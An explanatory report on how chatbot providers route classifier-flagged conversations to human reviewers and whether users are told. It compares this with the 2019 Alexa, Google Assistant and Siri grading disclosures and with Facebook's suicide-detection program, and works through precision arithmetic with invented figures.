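# Human review of flagged chatbot conversations, and whether users are told

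## How a flagged conversation reaches a human reader

A chatbot is a program that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. The most widely used is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in 2022. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude work in much the same way. People use chatbots for help with homework and code, and also tell them things they tell nobody else. The programs run on servers the company controls, so the company receives every message, though nobody who works there ever looks at the great majority of them.

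Providers use software to scan what users type and flag conversations that suggest suicide, violence or some other danger. They pass some of these to employees or contractors, who read them and decide whether to act on the account or alert someone. In this report, *safety review* means this process, and *reviewers* are the people who read the conversations.

Human review of a flagged conversation can lead to an arrest. On 29 May 2026 the sheriff's office of Palm Beach County, Florida, arrested a 25-year-old financial analyst who had allegedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend before the end of the month. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 reconstructed the sequence from Palm Beach Post reporting in *第一个被AI报警抓进去的人* (2026). An automatic system flagged the chats and passed them to OpenAI's reviewers, and OpenAI reported them to law enforcement. The FBI forwarded the logs to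 the sheriff's office about six days before the arrest, and detectives compared them with text messages the man had sent the woman before judging the threat credible. According to Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026), an arrest report from another Florida case gives the same order of events for Claude: automatic flag, human review, police. Anthropic had not confirmed that case when the article appeared.

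### From a score to a decision

The following example traces one message through the review process. The message, scores and people are invented, but the order of the steps follows OpenAI's description of its process.

A user types, "I know what time he leaves for work. Tomorrow he won't make it to the car." A *classifier*, software that scores a message or conversation for categories such as self-harm or planned violence, gives it 0.83 out of 1 for planned violence and 0.02 for self-harm. The violence score is above the company's threshold of 0.80, so the conversation gets a *flag*, a mark that sends it on for further handling.

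The company chooses the threshold, which affects how many messages reach a human reader. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, sued OpenAI. According to their complaint, OpenAI's software flagged 377 messages in his chats for self-harm, of which 181 scored above 50 percent confidence and 23 above 90 percent. If a company sent every message above its threshold to a reader, a 90 percent threshold would have sent about an eighth as many messages from that account as a 50 percent threshold. Scores can also be too low. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI conceded that some content its software should have blocked had got through, usually because a classifier had underestimated its severity, and said it was adjusting its thresholds.

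The company also chooses which categories to score or search for, and a conversation that falls outside them does not reach a human reader. OpenAI's investigators at one time searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article reprinted by Khaleej Times.

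Once flagged, the invented conversation goes into a queue. A company can order the queue by score or category, so that a likely shooting is reviewed before a likely insult, but each conversation still waits until a reviewer is free. This wait can be the weak point of the process. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that has millions of ChatGPT messages to go through and cannot keep up.

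Eventually a first reader opens the conversation and applies a written policy, perhaps with a few minutes to decide. The reader would dismiss the flag if, for example, the user had earlier asked for help with a thriller narrated by a hired killer. But if the user had spent a week complaining about a named supervisor and had asked which of two car parks has cameras, the first reader would pass the conversation to a senior reader, who has more time, can see more of the account, and has the authority to involve outsiders.

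The company can dismiss the flag, warn the user, ban the account, or alert someone, such as the police or, for a teenager's linked account, a parent. Few cases reach the police. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that OpenAI counted just over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or about fifteen a week. OpenAI gave no breakdown, so the figure doesn't show how many conversations its staff read to make those referrals.

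### Why people read at all, and what they may see

Software could in principle handle flagged conversations entirely on its own, and for self-harm it already does a good part of the work. OpenAI has trained ChatGPT to give a crisis line number when a user expresses suicidal intent, which it can do without anyone reading the conversation.

The main argument for human review is that the words of a message often don't show what the writer means by them. "My sister will kill me when she sees the car" isn't meant literally, and a novelist may write threats as dialogue for a murderer. Quotation is the most awkward case. If a woman pastes in her ex-husband's death threats and asks whether she should go to the police, her message scores the same for violent language as if the threats were her own, and an automatic ban would fall on the person in danger. OpenAI gives this kind of reason in *Our commitment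 to community safety* (2026), writing that automated systems may pick up signals of concern "without fully capturing intent or nuance".

Flagging can also miss conversations that need review. A question about the opening hours of a bridge walkway is harmless from a tourist but worrying from someone who wrote an hour earlier about wanting to die. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) makes the general point that a request can look ordinary alone but mean something different after earlier signs of distress, which may be in a separate chat.

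It is less clear how long the argument from context will hold. OpenAI now lists "reasoning models" among its detection tools. These are language models that work through a problem step by step before they answer. Such a model can read a long conversation and recognise a thriller draft about as well as a hurried human reader. If so, the better reason for keeping people in the process is responsibility. A call to the police can send armed officers to someone's door, and a named employee who decided to make the call can explain that decision, answer for it and reverse it on appeal.

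Human readers are imperfect judges too. When OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to assess ChatGPT's answers in conversations about suicide, psychosis and emotional dependence, any two of them agreed on whether an answer was acceptable 71 to 77 percent of the time. They rated ChatGPT's answers rather than the danger a user posed, so the figure doesn't apply directly to reviews of flagged conversations. But reviewers working through a queue are unlikely to be more consistent than clinicians in a study.

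What a reviewer can see matters as much as who the reviewer is. At a minimum, a company can show the reviewer only the flagged message, but in the invented case that message would not show whether the user was the novelist or the stalker. The whole chat usually would. Past chats on the same account show whether a grievance is new or has been growing for weeks. The company can also show the identity behind the account, such as a name, an email address or payment details. A reviewer hardly needs this to judge a text, but the company needs it to send police to the right address. According to OpenAI, its reviewers assess the flagged content, the surrounding conversation and any relevant patterns of behaviour over time, with limited access and inside secure systems.

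Each extra layer of review makes a mistaken ban or call to the police less likely, but it also exposes more of the life of someone who may have done nothing wrong. For example, a reviewer who scrolls up to confirm that a flagged user is writing a novel also reads whatever else is in the earlier messages.

### Safety review and quality grading

People at chatbot companies also read conversations for *quality grading*, which is unrelated to danger. They rate the system's answers in a sample of conversations so that the company can improve them. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (2026), by Joseph Cox of the news site 404 Media, describes such work on ChatGPT, based on leaked internal documents and real prompts, some of which contained sensitive personal information.

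The two practices differ in ways that affect what a company ought to tell people, though to the user both may look like a stranger reading a private chat.

| | Safety review | Quality grading |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Decide whether a user is in danger or a danger to others, or has broken the rules | Rate and improve the system's answers |
| How a conversation comes up | A classifier's score passes a threshold, or someone reports it | The company draws a sample |
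| What the reader can do to the user | Dismiss, warn, ban, alert someone | As a rule, nothing |
| Can the user decline? | As a rule, no | Often, through a setting |

Of the differences between safety review and grading, users are most likely to misunderstand how conversations are selected. Someone who never writes about violence or suicide can reasonably expect to avoid safety review unless the classifier makes a mistake. That person's conversations can still be graded, because a sample can include a request for a cover letter as easily as a confession.

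A company can let users keep their conversations out of grading because it loses only some training material, so consumer guides such as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI paid contractors to read ChatGPT conversations* offer readers advice on protecting themselves. An opt-out from safety review would defeat the purpose of the review, because a person planning an attack would be among the first to use it. OpenAI's public description of its moderation includes a way to appeal a decision but no way to decline the reading. A person may therefore still read a user's flagged chats after the user has turned off their use for training, though it is natural to assume otherwise.

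### How many flags there are, and how many are right

The number of conversations a company could send to readers depends first on how common the danger is. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimates that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimates that 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15 percent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, and these groups overlap. A smaller share of messages, 0.05 percent, contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. OpenAI warned that these estimates "may change materially" as its methods improve, and that because the events are so rare, a small change in measurement can change the result considerably.

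ChatGPT had around 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026). Multiplying that by 0.15% gives 1.35 million people a week, a figure that also appears in Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). The estimate is rough because the percentage is some months older than the user count.

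The rest of this example is invented. Suppose a classifier has a *recall* of 90 percent, meaning it flags nine in ten of the people who belong to the category. Its false-positive rate is 0.1 percent, so each week it wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else. The company has a person read every flag for five minutes, and each reviewer works a 40-hour week without breaks.

The classifier then correctly flags 1,215,000 people and wrongly flags 898,650 of the 898.65 million others, for a total of about 2.11 million flags a week. Its *precision*, the share of flagged conversations that belong to the category sought, is 1,215,000 divided by 2,113,650, or about 57 percent. Reading the flagged conversations takes about 176,000 hours a week, the work of about 4,400 full-time readers.

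In general, if *p* is the share of users in the category, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is very small, the first term is close to zero and the second hardly changes. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that 0.001 percent of users, or one in 100,000, are seriously preparing to attack someone. The table shows this example beside the suicide example and adds a version with a stricter threshold, which cuts false positives to a tenth but lowers recall to 60 percent.

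| Per week, 900 million users | Suicidal planning (0.15%) | Rare danger (0.001%) | Rare danger, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the category | 1,350,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 1,215,000 | 8,100 | 5,400 |
| Wrongly flagged | 898,650 | 899,991 | 89,999 |
| Precision | 57% | 0.9% | 5.7% |
| Missed | 135,000 | 900 | 3,600 |
| Full-time readers | about 4,400 | about 1,900 | about 200 |

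With the same classifier, precision falls below 1 percent. For each person who belongs in the rare category, reviewers read the conversations of about 111 who don't. The stricter threshold makes the work manageable, with about 200 reviewers, but 17 of every 18 people whose conversations they read are still harmless, and the classifier now misses four in ten of the dangerous people. For half the flags to be correct at the original recall, the false-positive rate would have to drop from one in a thousand to about nine in a million.

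OpenAI explains the same effect with a medical comparison in a footnote to its October 2025 post. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A company that wants useful recall has to accept some false positives.

Different starting numbers would change these results, though mostly not the main one. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) puts ChatGPT at more than 1 billion weekly users by the end of August 2026, which raises every count by at least a ninth but doesn't change precision. The most doubtful assumption is the false-positive rate. A rate of 0.1 percent per person per week is hard to achieve with software that scores each message separately. If someone sends a hundred messages a week and each has a 0.1 percent chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one false flag is nearly 10 percent,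 assuming the errors are independent. A company can lower that chance by scoring whole conversations, or by running a slower, more thorough model over the first model's flags before a person sees them. Providers don't publish these error rates, so outsiders can't tell how much these methods help.

Precision measures how often flagged conversations fit a category, which is defined by what people write. Many people who write explicitly about suicide will never attempt it, and many who describe an attack will never carry one out. The share of reviewed conversations in which the user would actually have acted is therefore lower than the precision figure, probably by a lot.

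No company is known to read as many conversations as the first column lists. In August 2025 OpenAI described the staff who review conversations about harming others as "a small team". Given the numbers, it is fairly clear why a provider would leave most self-harm flags to automatic replies and have people read a narrower set. When the danger sought is rare, most of the people whose conversations reach a reader are harmless, unless the earlier filtering is extraordinarily good. This can happen without carelessness on anyone's part, and it means that whatever companies tell users about human review goes mainly to people who have done nothing to prompt it.

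### Where a user can be told

A company can tell users about human readers in five places, which differ in when users see the statement and how much it discloses.

A *policy notice* is a statement in the privacy policy or terms of use. It covers every user from the first day, but users have to open a legal document to find it. A *help-page notice* is a statement in a help article, blog post or transparency page, normally in plainer language. For example, OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, last updated in May 2026, includes the sentence "Our team may review flagged content to determine appropriate actions." This kind of notice reaches people who look for it, most of whom already suspect something.

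A *product notice* appears in the product before the user types, either at sign-up or beside the text box. For example, a line under the box might read "Staff may read conversations that our systems flag." Users don't have to look for the notice, and they see it while they can still decide what to write. Like the policy and the help page, though, it can only warn that staff might read a conversation, because nothing has been flagged yet.

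An *in-chat notice* appears in the conversation when it is flagged. Because the notice is about this user and this conversation, it is far more informative than a general notice, but companies may hesitate to use it for the same reason. It would teach someone planning violence to move the planning elsewhere, and might lead someone in despair to stop talking.

An *after-the-fact notice* tells the user later that a person has read the conversation. It can't change what the user wrote, but it is the only one of the five that reports a reading that has already happened. It differs from a notice of punishment. According to OpenAI's moderation page, the company "may" notify users of an enforcement action and give its reasons, and a banned user may well infer that somebody read the chat. The invented novelist gets no such message, because the reviewer who read chapter nine, and whatever came before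 it in the conversation, dismissed the flag and no enforcement followed. In the rare-danger example, more than 99% of the people whose conversations are read are in the novelist's position.

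## Voice assistants in 2019: recordings graded by people without users' knowledge

Years before ChatGPT existed, companies had people review private exchanges with machines. Between April and July 2019, reporters revealed that Amazon, Google and Apple had people listen to some recordings from Alexa, Google Assistant and Siri. These are *voice assistants*, programs that respond to spoken requests, such as to play a song or set a timer. They run on phones, watches and smart speakers, which are loudspeakers with built-in microphones that people keep in kitchens and bedrooms. The listeners graded how well the software had understood people, and weren't looking for anyone in danger.

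### Three disclosures in four months

Bloomberg reported first on Amazon, in an April article that the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2019) reprinted. Seven people who had worked on Alexa's voice review described the job. Reviewers transcribed each clip and annotated it so that the software would learn, for instance, that "Taylor Swift" meant the singer. Amazon had thousands of people doing this work, both employees and contractors, in places including Boston, Costa Rica, India and Romania. Reviewers in Bucharest worked nine hours a day, and each got through as many as 1,000 clips a shift.

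Most of the recordings were dull, but reviewers also heard a woman singing in the shower and a child screaming for help, and two of them believed they had heard a sexual assault. Amazon said it had procedures for workers who heard something distressing. Two employees in Romania said that when they asked for guidance on such cases, they were told it wasn't Amazon's job to interfere.

Amazon also said that reviewers had no direct access to information that could identify a customer. But a screenshot that Bloomberg saw showed the customer's first name, account number and device serial number beside the recording. Two weeks later Bloomberg reported that some team members could see users' geographic coordinates and paste them into mapping software to find a home address (Price 2019, update to *Amazon Workers Are Listening to What You Tell Alexa*). More people had access than the first report had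 suggested. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, put the number at some 30,000 Amazon workers between August 2018 and September 2019, according to Bloomberg Government's *Thirty Thousand Amazon Workers Could Access Alexa Data, FTC Says* (2023). That figure counts everyone who could have opened a recording, though most may never have done so. It comes from a complaint about children's privacy that Amazon settled for $25 million.

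In July VRT NWS, the Flemish public broadcaster's news service, published *Google employees are eavesdropping, even in your living room*. A man who worked for a Google subcontractor had shown its reporters the system he used, and they had listened to more than a thousand recordings. Thousands of people around the world worked with the same system, about a dozen of them on Dutch. These reviewers corrected automatic transcripts in detail, including coughs, and noted whether the speaker was a man, a woman or a child. They heard bedroom conversations, family arguments, business calls and many medical questions. One reviewer had to transcribe a recording of a woman who was clearly in distress, and said there were no clear guidelines for such a case. The only specific instructions about sensitive material covered account numbers and passwords.

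Google had replaced each user name with a serial number, but the reporters still found several speakers from the addresses they had said aloud, and played them their own voices. One couple recognised their son and grandchild. Reviewers who didn't know how to spell a name or a street had to look it up on Google or Facebook, and often found out who was talking that way.

Later that month, a contractor for Apple spoke anonymously to The Guardian about Siri. Apple's contractors graded whether the user had meant to activate Siri, whether Siri could reasonably have helped, and whether its response was appropriate. The whistleblower described hearing doctors with patients, business deals, what sounded like drug deals, and couples having sex. IAPP's *Former contractor offers details on listening to Siri recordings* summarises a tamer account that another former contractor gave to the Irish Examiner.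 That contractor listened to more than 1,000 recordings a shift, each a few seconds long and most of them plain commands, with occasional personal data. The two accounts are compatible, because a grader at that pace would hear two intimate recordings a day even if only one in 500 was intimate.

The table sets out how each company described the practice at the time and what users could have learned from it.

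| | Alexa | Google Assistant | Siri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of recordings that people heard, according to the company | "an extremely small sample" | About 0.2 percent | Less than 1 percent of daily activations |
| Information shown with a recording | First name, account number, device serial number | A serial number in place of the user name | No Apple ID, but location, contact details and app data, according to the whistleblower |
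| What the company told users | It used requests to train its speech software | It recorded and stored what users said | It used the data to help Siri "understand you better" |
| Explicit mention of human listeners | None | None | None |
| Way to decline | A setting for some uses, though reviewers might still hear the recordings | A setting for some uses | Switching Siri off |

None of the three policy notices was strictly false. Any engineer in the field would have known that "training" speech software involves people typing out what was said, but an ordinary customer would not, and the companies' publicity suggested otherwise. Google's Dutch branch had made a video that asked whether Google eavesdrops and answered with a flat no. In January 2019, Apple had put up a billboard at a trade show promising that "what happens on your iPhone stays on your iPhone."

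The percentages in the table also make review seem rarer than it was, because they are shares of recordings, not of users. Suppose someone makes ten requests a day and Google picks one recording in 500 at random. Over a month of 300 requests, the chance that a person hears at least one of them is 1 − 0.998³⁰⁰, or about 45 percent. Over a year it is above 99.9 percent. Google's selection wasn't random. According to VRT, commands went to reviewers when the software had difficulty with them, so people with an unusual accent or a noisy home probably had more of their speech heard than others.

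### Recordings nobody meant to make

A voice assistant is supposed to send sound to the company only after the user presses a button or says a *wake word*, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri". To detect the word, software on the device constantly compares short pieces of audio with the word's pattern. When the match is close enough, the device starts recording and sends what follows to the company's servers. The software can only estimate how likely a match is, so requiring a closer match makes the device less likely to start recording during ordinary talk but more likely to ignore people who mumble. Setting a classifier's threshold for flagging chats involves the same trade-off.

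Devices often recorded by accident. The French words *avec sa* could set off Alexa, and the Spanish *hecho* could be mistaken for "Echo", the name of Amazon's speaker and an alternative wake word. The sound of a zip often set off Siri. An Apple Watch started listening without a wake word if its wearer raised an arm and then spoke. The whistleblower named the watch and Apple's HomePod speaker as the most common sources of mistaken recordings. Some clips from the watch lasted 30 seconds.

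Accidental recordings were not rare. VRT heard more than a thousand Google recordings, and 153 of them, roughly 15 percent, contained no "Okay Google", though nobody has shown that this set was typical. Amazon's reviewers each transcribed as many as 100 recordings a day in which nobody had called Alexa, and they had to transcribe them whether or not the activation was a mistake. Engineers need examples of false activations to reduce them, so the grading process included the recordings that people would most have wanted to keep out of it.

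Accidental activation made the policy notices a weak defence, even if a court would accept consent by policy in general. Amazon wrote that it used "your requests to Alexa" to train its systems, but someone recorded by accident while quarrelling with a spouse has made no request. Amazon's website also said that it stored no audio unless the Echo detected the wake word or someone pressed a button, which was true only if "detected" included false detections. When asked whether it was always listening, Siri gave the scripted answer "I only listen when you're talking to me." The Apple contractor called that answer patently false and wanted Apple to withdraw it.

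Consent is also difficult because the person recorded may never have dealt with the company. The data protection authority of the German city-state of Hamburg (HmbBfDI) pointed out in its *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2019* (2020) that the risk falls on everyone in the room, including relatives, flatmates, colleagues and visitors. The device's owner may have clicked through a policy, but a visiting child or a patient whose doctor is wearing an Apple Watch has not.

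### What owners knew

Florian Schaub, a University of Michigan professor who had researched privacy and smart speakers, told Bloomberg that people don't necessarily think of another human listening to what they tell a speaker at home. He thought they had learned to assume the machines were "just doing magic machine learning". This is an expert's judgement rather than a measurement, but it fits what happened when VRT played people their own recordings. One man, clearly surprised, said the voice was undeniably his.

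In *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users*, published the same year, Nathan Malkin and colleagues surveyed 116 owners of Amazon and Google speakers. Almost half didn't know that the companies were keeping their recordings permanently, or that they could review the recordings themselves. Only a quarter had ever done so. People who don't know that a recording exists are unlikely to suspect that a stranger will listen to it, but the finding concerns storage and doesn't show how many owners knew about human reviewers.

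Two Amazon reviewers told Bloomberg that users often speculated aloud about who was on the other end, with questions such as "Do you work for the NSA?" and "Alexa, is someone else listening to us?" The reviewers who heard these questions had no way to answer. The questions show that some owners were suspicious, but they do not show that owners knew about the reviewers. Those who mentioned the NSA were thinking of a spy agency rather than a transcriber working to a quota in Bucharest. The anecdote also does not show how common such doubts were, because reviewers heard only a small selection of clips and remembered the striking ones.

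### Suspensions and new settings

The GDPR, the European data protection law, normally leaves a company to the regulator in the country of its European headquarters, which for Google is Ireland. But another country's regulator can act for up to three months when people's rights need urgent protection. The Hamburg authority opened proceedings to forbid Google's human review for that period, and Google promised not to transcribe any recordings in the EU for at least three months from 1 August 2019, according to CDRinfo's *Google to Stop Assistant Speech Data Transcription in EU* (2019). A news report collected by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre noted that Hamburg's action was apparently the first use of this emergency power.

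It is less clear how much the threat of a ban achieved. The authority writes in its annual report that it prohibited the reviews and that Google complied, but Google said it had told the authority on 26 July that it had already stopped them across Europe. The leak to VRT was probably the main reason Google stopped, and the proceedings probably made it harder for Google to resume the reviews quietly.

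On 26 August, Hamburg's commissioner, Johannes Caspar, declared that Google Assistant did not yet meet essential requirements for operation, according to the German news item *Google Assistant* (2019). The annual report gives two conditions for a restart. Google would have to get users' active consent before storing their audio, and warn them that the device might switch on by mistake and record without their noticing. In the terms used for chatbots, the authority was asking for a product notice and did not regard a policy notice as enough.

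The authority also questioned Facebook, whose Messenger app could transcribe voice messages for users in the United States. People had listened to some of the messages to check the software's transcripts. Facebook had not offered the feature in the EU, but it had overlooked Europeans who sent voice messages to Americans. The company counted five affected people in Germany. Their version of the app did not have the feature, so they could not have learned of the practice from their settings.

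Apple suspended Siri grading worldwide at the start of August. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that Apple would stop using contractors to listen in while it reviewed the system. Consumer Reports (2019) noted that later that month Apple announced how grading would resume. It would use only recordings from users who had opted in, have its own employees review them instead of contractors, and delete recordings that Siri had made by accident. The deletion promise is weaker than it sounds because software that could reliably recognise an accidental recording wouldn't have made it, so a person has to hear at least some of these recordings before Apple can know to delete them.

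Amazon and Google chose different defaults. In August 2019 Amazon added a setting to the Alexa app that let users opt out of human review of their recordings. In September Google said it would send audio to reviewers only if users had opted in, and that existing users would have to confirm their choice first. The default also affects whether users learn about the review, because a company that needs consent has to ask every user, while an opt-out can sit in a menu that few people open. Amazon and Apple also made it easier to delete stored recordings that year, which limits future listening but doesn't undo reviews that have already happened.

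### Two settlements and a criminal investigation

Users in California sued both Apple and Google in 2019, and both companies eventually paid without a trial. Apple agreed to pay $95 million in a proposed settlement filed on 31 December 2024, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Apple agrees to pay $95 million to settle lawsuit alleging Siri eavesdrops* (2025). Judge Jeffrey White approved it on 4 September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple’s $95 Million Deal Over Siri Recordings Gets Final Nod* (2025), and signed an amended order on 22 September. The plaintiffs' law firm, Lowey, dates the approval to 16 October in *The Courts Granted Final Approval for Apple Siri Litigation for $95 Million*. One class member appealed in November but withdrew the appeal within two weeks, and payments began on 23 January 2026, according to Open Class Actions' *Apple Paid $95 Million Over Siri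 Secretly Recording You*. Apple also agreed to delete individual Siri recordings collected before October 2019. It admitted no wrongdoing, according to CertPro (2025).

The plaintiffs complained, among other things, that Siri users didn't know about human listeners, according to Courthouse News' *Judge approves $95 million Apple settlement over Siri privacy case* (2025). The settlement is narrower than that complaint, because under the order in *Lopez v. Apple, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) it covers only US owners and buyers of Siri devices whose private communications Apple obtained or shared "as a result of an unintended Siri activation". A customer who deliberately asked Siri about a rash can't claim under the settlement on the ground that a contractor graded the question.

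Google's settlement came a year later and covers more people. The parties filed the $68 million agreement on 23 January 2026 (Insurance Journal, *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million*, 2026). Judge Beth Labson Freeman gave it preliminary approval on 19 March (Bloomberg Tax, *Google Assistant $68 Million Privacy Settlement Gets First Nod*, 2026) and final approval on 13 October. It pays people who bought Google-made devices. It also pays users, and members of their households, whose speech Google Assistant recorded by mistake or whose recordings went to outside review companies, as PPC Land explained when the terms came out. Google denies wrongdoing.

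About 1.49 million people filed claims, as Rijo reports in *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval* (2026). Buyers can expect roughly $18 to $56 each, several times the $2 to $10 or so that people in the privacy group can expect. Buyers get more because the court had earlier refused to let users whose recordings went to human reviewers sue as a group. Only the buyers could go ahead together, with claims for breach of contract and unfair competition. Neither case produced a ruling on whether a company breaks the law when it lets people listen to deliberate requests without telling users.

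Both lawsuits also alleged that the companies used overheard conversations to target advertising. The evidence for this is much thinner than the evidence for grading, which all three companies acknowledged once reporters asked. Apple says it "has never used Siri data to create marketing profiles". The Hamburg authority set up a laboratory in early 2019 to test apps because it had received so many complaints about advertisements that seemed to echo private conversations. By the end of the year it had been unable to prove any case of unauthorised microphone use, though it cautioned that voice assistants are closed systems and harder to inspect than ordinary apps.

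Thomas Le Bonniec graded Siri recordings in Ireland in 2019 for the subcontractor Globe Technical Services, according to a Politico report quoted in Tsai's *French Siri Spying Lawsuit*. He took his evidence to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, which filed a criminal complaint with the Paris prosecutor on 13 February 2025, according to its *Violation massive de données personnelles sensibles par Siri, l'assistant vocal d'Apple* (2025). The alleged offences include invasion of privacy, unlawful processing of personal data and deceptive commercial practice, according to TechRadar's *Did Siri break the law?* The allegation of deceptive practice is the most relevant to whether users were told, because it concerns what Apple led its customers to believe.

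Bloomberg Law's *Apple Faces Probe in France Over Voice Recordings Made by Siri* (2025) reported that the prosecutor's office said on 6 October 2025 it had referred the investigation to France's cybercrime office. Apple pointed to a blog post from that January about its use of recordings and declined to comment further. Six years after the first disclosures, outsiders still did not know how many recordings Apple had made since 2014. Le Bonniec told Politico that he wanted investigators to find out that number and where Apple keeps the recordings, according to SC Media.

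### From graded audio to flagged text

Contractors now grade ChatGPT conversations much as they graded Siri clips, and users who are told only that their data is used "to improve our services" know no more about these contractors than Amazon's customers did. Removing the account name does even less to protect a user's identity in a typed conversation than it did in a recording. A clip of a few seconds may or may not contain an address, but a long chat about a divorce will usually contain enough to identify the couple. In 2019 the public learned the details from workers who broke confidentiality, although the companies could have explained the practice first in a sentence or two.

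Accidental activation has no close counterpart in a typed chat. A chatbot user has to write a message and send it, so a company can argue more plausibly than Apple could that the user meant it to have the text. The user may not have meant for a person to read it, though. People outside the conversation can still be exposed, as when a user pastes in a friend's messages to ask for advice, but the user chose to share them.

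The opt-in that Apple and Google adopted wouldn't work for safety review, because the people a safety team is looking for would be the least likely to opt in. The material is also different. Siri's graders mostly heard song requests and timers, and only occasionally something intimate. Safety reviewers read only flagged conversations, so even when a user is harmless, they are likely to be reading some of the most private things that person has written.

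Amazon's Romanian reviewers were told that a suspected assault was none of the company's business, and the Apple contractor could report an accidental recording "only as a technical problem". Users therefore lost some privacy but ran almost no risk that a listener would act on what they said, and a person in danger got no help. A chatbot company's safety reviewers can act on what they read, so users have more reason to want to know about them than they had to know about transcribers.

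## Facebook's suicide detection: flagged posts read by staff since 2017

Facebook began using a classifier in 2017 to pick out posts that suggested suicide risk and send them to staff, two years before reporters exposed the Alexa and Siri graders. The staff reviewed posts for safety rather than to grade quality, and they could have the police sent to a user's home. The New York Times wrote in December 2018 that Facebook's system might be "the world's largest suicide threat screening and alert program", according to ECRI's *Facebook and Real-Time Screening for Suicide* (2019).

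Facebook had earlier relied on its users to report posts that suggested a risk of suicide. From 2011, users could report a friend's post, and Facebook would email the friend and suggest calling a crisis line, according to CBS News' *Facebook Screens Posts For Suicide Risk, And Health Experts Have Concerns*. Facebook increased its screening after several people streamed their suicides on Facebook Live in early 2017, according to Advisory Board (2019). In March 2017, it added suicide prevention tools to live video. *Building a Safer Community With New Suicide Prevention Tools* (Callison-Burch, Guadagno and Davis, 2017) presented these as a way to help people in real time. In November, *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (Rosen, 2017) announced that Facebook was expanding the use of its detection software beyond the United States.

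### How a post reached a reviewer

Facebook's engineers began with a list of words and phrases associated with suicide. The list worked badly because it also matched posts that weren't meant literally, such as students writing that their homework makes them want to kill themselves. According to a technical post (Facebook, 2018), the engineers then trained a machine learning classifier on posts that friends had reported and reviewers had already judged.

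The reports that reviewers had dismissed were especially useful for training the classifier. According to *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (Card, 2018), the team had few suicidal posts to train on, while almost everything else on Facebook could serve as a counterexample. Most of these counterexamples were too easy to tell apart from a suicidal post. The dismissed reports were harder because the posts had worried a friend, so training on them improved the classifier on the cases it had been getting wrong.

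The first version split a post into short runs of words and gave each run a weight, positive if the words were more common in suicidal posts and negative if less common. A second classifier did the same for the comments. The engineers later added neural networks that could treat words of similar meaning alike. A *random forest*, a method that averages the results of many decision trees, then combined these scores with facts such as the hour and day of the week. If the final score was high enough, the post went to a reviewer.

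Comments helped separate emergencies from less urgent distress. Friends of people in imminent danger tended to write things like "Tell me where you are", while less urgent posts drew offers such as "Call anytime". The software scored each comment and used the highest score on a post, the average, and several points in between. If nineteen friends replied to a post with jokes and one asked whether anybody had heard from the writer since last night, that one comment would sharply raise the highest score but barely change the average.

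This design probably worked least well for isolated people. The software had less evidence to assess when a person's friends didn't comment, and it was trained on posts that somebody had noticed and reported.

Facebook also used software to decide which reported posts its staff should read first. *Ethics and artificial intelligence* (Gomes de Andrade, Pawson, Muriello and colleagues, 2018), the company's own paper on the system, describes this ranking as a stage between waiting for reports and searching for posts that nobody had reported. Rosen wrote that reports marked as urgent reached local authorities twice as quickly as others. This comparison somewhat overstates the software's effect, since reviewers would presumably have acted faster on the most alarming posts anyway.

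A member of Facebook's Community Operations team read each flagged post, following the same procedure as for a post reported by a friend. Facebook told Business Insider that these first readers didn't see the user's name (*Inside Facebook's suicide algorithm*, 2019). If they thought the danger might be imminent, they passed the post to a more experienced team, which could see more information about the user. Members of that team had worked in fields such as law enforcement and suicide hotlines. Daniel Reidenberg, a suicide prevention expert who helped launch the program, had urged Facebook to look at users' profiles and past activity because he thought context was one of the only ways to judge risk accurately.

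Reviewers could dismiss the flag, have Facebook show the user help-line numbers and suggestions for contacting a friend, or call emergency services. A call usually led to a *wellness check*, a visit by police or other responders to see whether someone is safe. Software also helped by gathering information on the person's location.

### Ten calls a day, with no accuracy figures

Rosen reported more than 100 wellness checks in the month before the November 2017 announcement. A year later, Antigone Davis, Facebook's head of safety, put the past year's total at 3,500, or about ten a day, in MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018). Her total excluded checks prompted by user reports. Card had put the number at "over 1,000" two months before Davis spoke, so either checks had risen steeply or, more likely, Card's figure was already out of date.

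Facebook would not say how many of the 3,500 checks had found a real emergency. Mason Marks, a doctor and legal scholar who studied the system, criticised the company for withholding such data about software that could lead police to visit someone's home. Outsiders also couldn't calculate the classifier's precision, because they didn't know how many posts staff had read.

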